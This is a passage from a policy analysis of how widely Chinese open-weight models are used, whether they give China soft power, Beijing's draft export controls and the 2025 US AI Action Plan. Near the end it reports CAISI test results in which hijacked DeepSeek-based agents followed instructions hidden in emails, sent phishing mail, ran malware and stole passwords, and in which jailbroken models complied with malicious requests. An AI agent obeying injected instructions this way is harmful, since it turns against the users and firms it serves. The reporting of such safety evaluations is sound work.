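Researchers at Chinese institutions favoured Chinese models specifically, rather than open-weight models in general. They used other open-weight models in 15.0% of papers, compared with 18.5% for papers with no China link. The study can't show whether the reason was price, performance in Chinese, ease of access or something else.

Open-weight use in this sample rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Papers from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points of that rise, or 44.0% by Dunivin's calculation. (The 44.0% open-weight share in the first table matches by coincidence.) Papers with no China link also moved toward open weights, contributing 9.2 points, but they were twice as likely to use a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one.

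The main weakness is missing data. Dunivin could identify a country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026, compared with 77.1% of single-family papers overall. Papers using open-weight models lacked an identifiable country more often than others, so the 37.1% and the 9.2% are both probably too low. In 2026, papers by authors with Chinese names also lacked one more often, which suggests that many of the missing Qwen papers came from China. The missing papers are unlikely to reverse such a wide gap between the groups, but they make its exact size uncertain.

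Dunivin's numbers are a better measure of how much researchers use Chinese open models than those in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which seem to contradict them. That paper found that American and Chinese researchers engage with these models at broadly similar rates. But it counted any mention of a model, and searched only titles and abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. A paper that criticises Qwen or tests it against ten rivals therefore counts the same as one that relies on it. American and Chinese researchers could easily discuss Qwen equally often while the Chinese researchers use it much more.

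### GitHub forks and American patents

Jin and colleagues also studied GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted how often developers "forked" projects, or copied them to their own accounts, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, their expansion in October 2023 and a further revision in December 2024. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, and Chinese developers with American ones.

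On average, Chinese developers made 0.143 more forks per language-model project per week after these events, while American developers made 0.012 more. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. Jin and colleagues suggest that the controls made open models more valuable to people in China, who could no longer count on American chips and services.

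This is plausible, but a comparison of the weeks before and after an event can't establish it. Comparing Chinese developers with American ones accounts for changes that affected both equally, but not for anything else that excited Chinese AI developers in the same weeks. For example, DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 event. There were also only four events.

A bigger problem is how the study distinguishes the two countries. Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were, so they guessed from the time of day. They assigned forks made in hours 0 through 17 to China and later ones to the United States, which gives China 18 hours of every day. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" forks include any made during the European or Indian working day or the New York morning.

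This part of the study measures who copied open projects, not where the models came from. Chinese developers also copied American open models extensively. A separate comparison of forks of particular models bears more directly on the spread of Chinese ones. In that comparison, Chinese and American developers took up newly released models at similar rates at first, but growth levelled off earlier among the Americans. The comparison uses the same time-of-day method, and a fork doesn't show that anyone ran the model.

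By contrast, Jin and colleagues found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek in the text of American patent applications and granted patents, but many to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. They argue that companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents, and that the patent record therefore understates the models' commercial role. As partial support, they note that researchers at American companies do mention Chinese models in their papers.

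The near absence of Chinese models from patents may also reflect publication delays. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after it is filed, so an application that mentioned R1 and was filed in the week of the model's release would not have been published until July 2026. Llama and ChatGPT were released about two years before R1, which gave applications mentioning them more time to appear. The near absence is therefore weak evidence that American companies don't use Chinese models, and equally weak evidence that they are hiding their use.

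### The 80% claim and three companies

The best-known statistic about American startups' use of Chinese models began as one investor's guess. In August 2025 The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying there was an 80% chance that startups pitching to the firm were using "a Chinese open-source model". Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* repeated the figure as if it described companies the firm had already invested in, and used it to support the claim that most American startups begin with Chinese models. Others soon applied it to all new American startups.

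The 80% figure covers only startups that pitch to one firm, and probably only those that build on open models. The quotation is ambiguous on the second point, but the narrower reading fits better with Ramp's data, in which OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate business spending. Under that reading, if a quarter of the startups used open models, 80% of that quarter would be only a fifth of the total. Casado gave no count under either reading, and he has been a vocal advocate of American investment in open models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, says that most American AI startups "seem to be" using Chinese weights "somewhere in their stack", which is just as hard to check.

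The evidence is firmer for three larger companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They obtained documents, written answers and briefings from the three companies, and published a report that November.

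Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. House committees cited his remark when they opened an investigation into the company's use of Chinese models, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". DoorDash said it had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

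Anysphere, which makes Cursor, went furthest by building its main proprietary model on one from Moonshot AI. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), Anysphere launched Composer 2 to more than a million daily users in March 2026, and within hours a developer discovered that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. People who use Cursor may depend on a Chinese model without choosing to. The usual measures don't capture this kind of use well, because Anysphere could have downloaded Kimi once and then served it to a million people under another name.

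All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese models compete well on all four. These cases show that large American companies use Chinese models in important products, but not how common this is, since the committees chose companies they already had reason to suspect. The committees' report concludes that Chinese open-weight models are "widely used across the American economy" but that much of this use is "hard to track".

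### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that developers who build on an open model now usually choose a Chinese one, most often Qwen. Downloads, derivative models and scientific papers all support this. Each measure is flawed, but in different ways. Automated tests, for instance, can inflate download counts but not the number of scientists who report using Qwen.

Researchers at Chinese institutions have clearly adopted Chinese models on a large scale. Researchers without a link to China have begun to adopt them, but in 2026 about nine in ten of their papers that used a single model family used a non-Chinese one. American companies that choose models through OpenRouter now send most of their tokens to Chinese models, and their spending suggests they do so mainly for routine work where price matters. The share for American business as a whole is unknown, but the little spending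 data available suggests it is much smaller. The general public mostly uses American products.

There is the least evidence about the countries that matter most to the competition argument. Its supporters worry about which models governments and companies in Asia, Africa and Latin America will build on, but most of these measures either compare the United States with China or don't record where users are. Dunivin's "no China link" group combines Kenya, Brazil and Germany with the United States. McBride and others may be right that countries in these regions are adopting Chinese models, but the global totals can't confirm it, let alone show that China gains influence from it.

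## Whether widely used open models give a country soft power

McBride, Brooks and Fang assumed that a country gains influence when foreigners build on its models, and many writers now call this influence soft power. In Gardels's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Andrew Ng explains how it might work by comparing models to Hollywood films. He says that a model's answer to a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 reflects the values of the country that made the model. He adds that companies which build products on Chinese models make China part of their supply chain. Of these two kinds of influence, only the first has much to do with soft power as political scientists use the term.

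### Soft power and three things that resemble it

Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who coined the term "soft power", defined it in his 2004 book *Soft Power* as the ability to get what you want through attraction rather than coercion or payment. He traced it to a country's culture, its political values, and its foreign policies when others see them as legitimate. He also warned against confusing a popular product with power, writing that the popularity of Pokémon games doesn't guarantee Japan the policies it wants.

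A Brazilian health ministry that ran its patient hotline on Qwen would give China soft power only if Brazilian officials came to admire China, or to share its aims, and acted differently as a result. Alibaba's market share would rise whatever the officials thought of China. If changing to another model would take a year, the ministry would also depend on Alibaba, and a threat to cut it off would be coercion. If the ministry had to store its records in a format Alibaba chose, Alibaba would have some control over technical standards.

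People who write about open models and soft power often mean one of the other three. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) call open models a critical part of how both countries wield soft power. But they want America to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology and infrastructure, which sounds more like dependence. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that the country whose models become the world's building blocks will have lasting influence over security and standards, which could be true even if nobody liked that country.

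The full argument has four premises:

1. Open models spread widely.
2. People who build on them take on the developer's values, standards or supply chain.
3. The developer's government can turn this into influence.
4. American open models would displace Chinese ones.

The usage data support the first premise for developers who choose among open models, but the support is much weaker for businesses as a whole or the general public. The other three premises need separate evidence.

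### Whether values travel with the weights

Chinese law gives developers a reason to train political views into their models. Rules from 2023 require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "socialist core values". *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the testing standard that followed in 2024, which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. If a developer trains these refusals into a model and then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets the refusals too. CAISI has found censorship in DeepSeek's models.

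The best-known attempt to remove the censorship took only a few weeks. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that Beijing censors. Perplexity said it had identified about 300 censored topics with the help of human experts and trained the model on about 40,000 prompts. It reported that the new version answered such questions and reasoned about as well as the original. Perplexity ran these tests itself, and they could only check for censorship it knew to look for. Still, anyone could download the retrained model. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise report that various investigations found the censorship fairly easy to remove, and that the prospect of censorship doesn't deter many business users.

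Most companies that adapt a Chinese model, though, want to improve something other than its politics, such as its Japanese writing. To test the effect of such adaptation, Ito and Takaguchi put 300 politically sensitive questions to 25 open models, using a test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They counted how often each model refused or used a stock phrase such as "as an AI language model".

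| Models tested | Refused or used a stock phrase |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% |
| 4 Japanese models built on Qwen | 11.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% |

The average for the Japanese models is misleading because two of them never refused, while the other two had refusal rates of 11.0% and 35.7%. Of the two that refused, one stated that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China, and the other called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. The developers had trained all four models further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not work out why the political behaviour largely disappeared from only two of them.

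The study's exact rates are unreliable. Ito and Takaguchi asked the questions in Chinese, although the developers had adapted these models for Japanese users. Many of the questions were loaded, such as one on how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence. A cautious model from any country might refuse such questions, and one Llama 2 model refused 21.3% of the time. The method also looks for set phrases, so it would miss a model that fluently repeats Beijing's position without using them. Even so, models that Japanese companies had retrained did give the political answers.

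So people can remove the censorship if they try, but it can also survive retraining done for another purpose. This supports a modest version of the second premise, that some people outside China will receive Chinese political answers without having chosen them, especially where developers lack the time or skill to check. They may not believe those answers. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, told Gardels that models everywhere will carry local taboos, including Western ones about race and gender. If Lee is right, governments will expect to adapt any model they use, including the politics of a foreign one.

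### Rakuten, SEA-LION and the cost of leaving

Government-backed AI projects in rich countries such as Japan and Singapore also rely on Chinese models. In March 2026 the Japanese e-commerce company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly with money from a government AI programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who inspected the model's configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek-V3. Singapore's national AI programme built a flagship version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen3.

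Both countries have put Chinese models into their supply chains. But developers there hold the weights and can keep using them whatever happens in China. If DeepSeek never released another model, Rakuten AI 3.0 would work just as well. Rakuten would have a problem only when it wanted a better base model for its next version. It would then have to repeat its testing and Japanese-language training on someone else's model, which would cost far less than training one from scratch.

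Singapore has already changed the base model for SEA-LION, building earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before it used Qwen. Llama's rapid decline also suggests that building on an open model doesn't lock developers in, so they should be able to leave Alibaba's models as easily as they left Meta's.

Meinhardt and colleagues point out that customers become more dependent on a supplier when it bundles more parts together, from the chips to the model. Huawei, for example, offers DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. A bank that rents the model, the storage and the computers from Huawei can't leave just by downloading a different model. Meinhardt and colleagues also suggest that Singapore's choice may bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

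There is less evidence that open models set technical standards. The most widely copied standard for sending requests to a language model came from OpenAI, whose main models are closed, and DeepSeek made its API compatible with that standard.

### What Beijing could do with a popular model

*Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, holds that the Communist Party treats these systems as tools for political control and great-power competition. That would give Beijing a motive to pressure foreign users, but how much pressure it could apply depends on what those users get from China.

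| What the user gets from China | What Beijing or the developer could do | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | Almost nothing | Nobody |
| Future models and updates | Delay them, keep them closed, or release weaker ones | Rakuten and Singapore, at their next upgrade |
| Licence terms | Tighten them for the next model | Companies that host the model for others |
| Hosting | Cut off access, raise prices, inspect data | Customers of Chinese APIs and clouds |
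| Chips | Limit supply | Buyers of complete Chinese systems |

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba followed Moonshot in using licences to seek a share of revenue from outside companies that host its Qwen3.8 models. Chips give China little leverage abroad for now. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that matching one Nvidia chip takes four Huawei chips, and that production is limited. It adds that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the leading models, so this leverage could grow.

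China therefore has the most leverage over people who use its models in the least open way. This complicates the soft-power argument, since open weights attract foreigners in large part because nobody can take them away. In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company has to publish its models to reach American customers because "people just don't accept your API". By this account, openness makes up for a lack of soft power. Similarly, the popularity of a model like Rakuten AI 3.0 can't do much for China's reputation if people learn where it came from only by reading its configuration files.

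Webster suggests that open models may still earn China some goodwill among people who build on its technology. China's government has also set up an institution that could make use of that goodwill. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for people from those countries.

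In Nye's terms, free training is closer to payment than to attraction, and governments may have joined for reasons unrelated to Qwen. Some people in China expect the models to bring influence. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who argues that countries which accept Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang favours this outcome and calls it "using technology to carry rules". This is the third premise, but Zhang is making a prediction, and nobody seems to have shown that Japan, Singapore or any other country changed a policy toward China because its developers had used a Chinese model.

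### The "Two Loops" argument

Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a case in *Two Loops* (2026) for open models' strategic value that doesn't depend on foreigners liking China. Luong describes two cycles. In the first, Chinese companies publish models, developers everywhere improve them, and the improvements help Chinese companies build the next ones. In the second, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots run small versions of these models and produce data about physical work. Companies use the data to improve the models, which then do more of the work.

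Luong's main point is that American export controls may be restricting the wrong thing if industrial AI comes to depend mostly on small models. The controls limit China's access to the advanced chips that companies need to train the largest models. They hardly affect a small model that inspects parts on a production line, because it needs much less computing power.

The first cycle is well documented. For instance, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen-based models on R1's outputs, and ByteDance adapted another Qwen model into a video-captioning model that became the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. The evidence for the second is weaker. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that factory data can be useful, but not that it gives China a growing advantage. Luong also reports serious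 obstacles. Data laws are strict, and Zhipu's cofounder Tang Jie complained that China's best data are "fragmented and scattered".

The second cycle also has little to do with who uses Chinese models abroad. A factory in Guangdong produces the same data whether or not a programmer in Nairobi can download Qwen, and a programmer who runs Qwen locally sends no data back to China. Luong's argument is a reason to worry about China's industrial strength, but a weak reason for the United States to compete for downloads.

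### What Beijing has said and done

The Chinese government's leverage over future models depends on whether it is able and willing to stop companies from releasing them. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues warned that the government's support for open weights might not last. They saw no sign of an imminent change, but thought a serious accident or a threat to national security could make officials turn against open weights quickly, as they had turned against China's big internet companies in 2020.

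Observers disagree about why the support exists. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) give five reasons in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila: training is relatively cheap in China, open releases bring prestige, they undercut American companies' prices, the state helps absorb the costs, and free models sell Chinese cloud services and hardware. They reject the common explanation that Chinese companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. They note that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company and releases the most open models.

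Alibaba's behaviour in 2026 makes that objection less convincing. It kept the strongest version of Qwen3.6 closed, which Webster thinks is most likely because Alibaba has the infrastructure to serve customers itself. It published the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 models but released its next flagship without them, as Ding and Anderson reported in November in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A company that publishes weights for business reasons can stop when those reasons change, even if Beijing wants it to continue.

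Xi's position is vaguer than some headlines suggested. In his speech at the July conference in Shanghai, he called for China to encourage "open source and openness", and also for security and control. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that neither the speech nor the WAICO announcement explicitly committed China to open models. Colville adds in *AI Under Heaven—01* that the Chinese phrase is broad enough to let Beijing withdraw the most advanced models later.

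Chinese officials had been discussing the risks of open models since at least 2025, when a government-backed safety framework warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. In May 2026 Chen Bing, a legal scholar, proposed three tiers of rules at a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register ordinary open models, submit advanced ones to security reviews and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. The commerce ministry also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their best models.

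On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), they would ban the export of 6 and require a licence for the other 17. A model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
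- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is among the world's leading models on specified measures.

Luong estimates that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations for Qwen3-Max in 2025, roughly a seventh of the first threshold. Kimi K3 already meets the second threshold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

The draft does not ban open releases. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), it would exempt technology that a company has already published, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cited analysts who said the new list would not impede technological exchange. Consultation closed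 on 15 November, and the main controls remain a proposal.

One part of the measures took effect at once. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that companies must now register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this requirement covers licensing model weights for use abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week to release models openly and license them overseas. The account also said the proposed controls would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through apps or APIs.

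This exemption could matter more than the controls. If a company needs permission to send its best weights abroad but can freely sell access to the same model from servers in China, it has a reason to sell access instead. Its foreign customers would then depend on a service that the company or Beijing could cut off. In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that China would start to restrict its models around late 2028. The first draft rules appeared two months after their paper, but the promised automatic licences are much milder than the delayed or restricted releases they expected.

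### Whether American open models would take their place

Developers download good American open models such as gpt-oss, but whether enough developers would switch from Chinese models depends partly on price. Luong reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a widely used index of capability. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Kimi K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

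Both comparisons are between an open Chinese model and a closed American one. An open American model of similar design would cost about as much to run as a Chinese one, since any hosting company could offer either. Funding its training is the harder problem. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Chinese provinces offer vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cost of cloud computing for training. An American company that gives away its best model has to recover the cost of training it some other way.

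Ito and Takaguchi think Qwen became popular with Japanese developers because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use with fewer limits than Llama's. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Daniels and Dohmen want the government to encourage other companies to do the same. They also want more support for American open models and a "recalibration" of export controls. Permissive licensing is probably the easiest of the three proposals to carry out, and Ito and Takaguchi's explanation of Qwen's popularity in Japan directly supports it.

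The United States also has a trust problem, which it made worse in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Ng told Gardels that this pushed many governments to look for AI that nobody could take away. Warning those governments about China may not help much. A Hudson Institute brief, based on research sponsored by Google, argues that developing countries in Southeast Asia want immediate benefits and find Chinese offers hard to resist, even when American technology is more advanced.

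Open American models would partly answer this complaint, because Washington couldn't switch off a model after it was downloaded, just as Beijing can't. For the same reason, they would give Washington little power over their users. The United States could still gain customers and perhaps some goodwill, and fewer countries would need Chinese suppliers for their next upgrade. But governments can use models from both countries. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to do this and avoid being tied to either country, which open weights make fairly easy.

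## The case for open models in the 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which made support for American open models official policy. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), covers them under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", with two paragraphs of argument and five recommendations. CSET notes that the 23-page plan consists of proposals and uses only tools the federal government already has.

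### Four reasons and five recommendations

The passage gives four reasons for valuing open models:

1. Startups can use them flexibly without depending on a closed provider.
2. Businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company.
3. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments.
4. Open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, which gives them "geostrategic value".

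The first three reasons apply whatever country a model comes from. A startup in Ohio can fine-tune Qwen as freely as an American model, and a hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own computers keeps its patient records on site. Only the fourth explains why the United States needs open models of its own, "founded on American values". It is also the least developed, because the White House did not explain how a widely used model would give the United States an advantage. There is also little evidence so far that open models set technical standards.

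The third reason includes training data, but most open models come without it, and the plan doesn't call for developers to publish it. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, written the day the plan came out, Lambert regretted this kind of gap. He wanted government to help produce "fully open" models, with data and code, and had co-written a submission to the White House for Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory that makes them. Even so, he thought the plan supported open models "for the right reasons".

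Its five recommendations are to:

- develop a better financial market for computing power;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme of the National Science Foundation;
- build a permanent organisation to run NAIRR;
- publish a new strategic plan for federal AI research;
- have NTIA bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

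The first addresses long contracts for computing power. According to Lambert, a startup or laboratory that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to commit to two or three years. At $2 an hour per chip, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, two years would cost about $35 million and two months $2.9 million. The White House wanted computing power to trade more like a commodity, with a spot market for immediate use and a forward market for future use at a price fixed today. A small developer could then buy only the two months it needed.

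None of the five recommendations pays anyone to train a leading open model. NAIRR gives modest amounts of computing power to many researchers, which Lambert considered crucial for academic work but not a way to build great open models. He also noted that American companies release few such models because there is little money in it. Lower chip prices would reduce the cost of a release but wouldn't give the company a way to earn that cost back.

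Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested using federal purchasing rules to support open-source technology, but the plan doesn't encourage agencies to use open models themselves, as FedScoop notes in *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025).

### What remained of the misuse argument

The open-models passage calls the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and says the government should create a "supportive environment". It does not mention misuse.

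Other parts of the plan address misuse. The White House told CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It expected the dangers in American models to show what foreign adversaries would soon have, much as NTIA had expected closed models to give warning of the risks from open ones. The plan also recommended requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Such screening works the same way whether an attacker got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

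But the plan doesn't say what should happen if CAISI finds that an open model, or one about to become open, is too dangerous. NTIA's 2024 report had at least proposed a procedure for this.

| | NTIA report, July 2024 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict published weights? | Not for now | No; the developer decides |
| What could change the answer | Evidence that crosses thresholds set in advance | Nothing specified |
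| Main ground | Too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions | Benefits to startups, other users and research, and geostrategic value |
| Competition with other countries | A few sentences on benefits | One of four reasons, and the only one specific to American models |
| NTIA's own job | Help the government monitor risks | Encourage small firms to adopt open models |

Developers could publish their weights under both Biden's policy and the Action Plan. The main change was that the government stopped waiting for evidence and began promoting open models. The plan's reasons for promoting them would hold equally well if the evidence of harm got worse, so it offers no way to decide when the risks of a release outweigh its benefits. Biden's executive order commissioned the NTIA report on open models, so Lambert understated it when he described the plan as a shift from an order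 that contained little about them.

### How the White House wrote it

The plan's official authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Dean Ball did most of the drafting. According to MeriTalk, he had joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, five months after he and McBride published their article on winning the "open source AI race".

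In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving government, Ball says that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version. He worked this fast because he had done most of the research before he arrived. More than 10,000 people and organisations had also sent comments, some of which he found extremely useful.

Ball then spent two and a half months getting agencies to agree. He sent each agency only the sections that named it or in which he thought it had a stake, because having the whole government comment on the whole plan would have been slow and might have led to leaks. This amounted to running 20 to 40 separate reviews at once. White House offices received the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies received it at the very end. When agencies disagreed, the person drafting the plan decided.

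Under this procedure, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation would have reviewed the open-models passage, since it names both. An agency worried about giving technology to China would have seen it early only if Ball thought to include that agency. The procedure also helps explain why the recommendations are modest. Ball wanted actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, and he calls the plan a "should" document with no "shalls".

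Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some administration officials worried about China benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared, and that officials were also disturbed to see American startups using DeepSeek. A good American open model would give those startups an alternative, but China could download it too. The plan backed open models, the option favored by those who worried more about the startups.

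Ball himself was wary of relying on competition with China. In an episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast recorded on his last day at the White House (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he said that politicians would eventually have to do better than "China, China, China", which he thought both parties used because they couldn't agree on anything else. He was talking about AI politics in general, but the description fits the open-models passage quite well, since a startup founder, a libertarian and a China hawk could all support it for different reasons.

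Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) found the plan's support for open models surprising, though not its motive of challenging China's lead in them. The British think tank exaggerated the surprise by writing that American companies had kept their models locked away until then, which overlooks Llama. It made a stronger criticism of the plan's export policy, which encourages American companies to sell allies "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and standards. Chatham House thought these would tie buyers to American suppliers, much as Huawei's bundles can tie customers to Chinese ones. It still saw an opportunity for countries like Britain to build on American open models without upsetting Washington.

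### CAISI tests DeepSeek

Under the plan's free-speech section, just before the open-models passage, CAISI was to test Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. A later section added tests for backdoors, other security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence". Lambert took this as a sign that the administration was unlikely to ban Qwen or DeepSeek soon.

CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. The main findings were:

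- **Capability:** the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.
- **Hijacking:** an AI agent reads emails or files while it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Agents built on R1-0528, an updated R1 and DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
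- **Jailbreaking:** with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Censorship:** the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A year earlier, his department's NTIA had looked for evidence of misuse to decide whether anyone should publish weights. The department now presented such evidence as a reason not to use a rival's products.

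The hijacking result suits that purpose because the victim is the company that uses the model. If a shipping firm lets a DeepSeek agent read its email and an attacker hijacks the agent to steal passwords, the firm could have avoided the theft by choosing a safer model. Jailbreaking, by contrast, usually harms other people, and the person who wants help with a crime chooses the model, so persuading firms to avoid DeepSeek does not stop a criminal from downloading it.

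### Chinese models or open models?

Lutnick's conclusion also holds only if the differences come from where the models were made. To separate the effect of nationality from that of openness, CAISI would have needed both open and closed models from each country, but it had only three of those four kinds.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| American | gpt-oss | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 |
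| Chinese | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | None |

Most of the American models were closed, while all three Chinese models were open and made by a single company. The only direct comparison between open models is gpt-oss against DeepSeek. CAISI published the capability scores for both in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open model. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on five of the eight benchmarks.

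| Benchmark | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and Kimi beat it on seven, though gpt-oss is a much smaller model. America's lead in capability came from its closed models, and these results don't support the claim that American AI dominates for a company that needs open weights.

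The jailbreaking gap is harder to explain by openness. If the four American models counted equally toward the 8% average, gpt-oss, the only open one, complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused them all. That is about a third of R1-0528's rate, so a developer can publish a model's weights without leaving it as easy to jailbreak as R1-0528. A likelier explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into safety training than OpenAI did, or did it less well.

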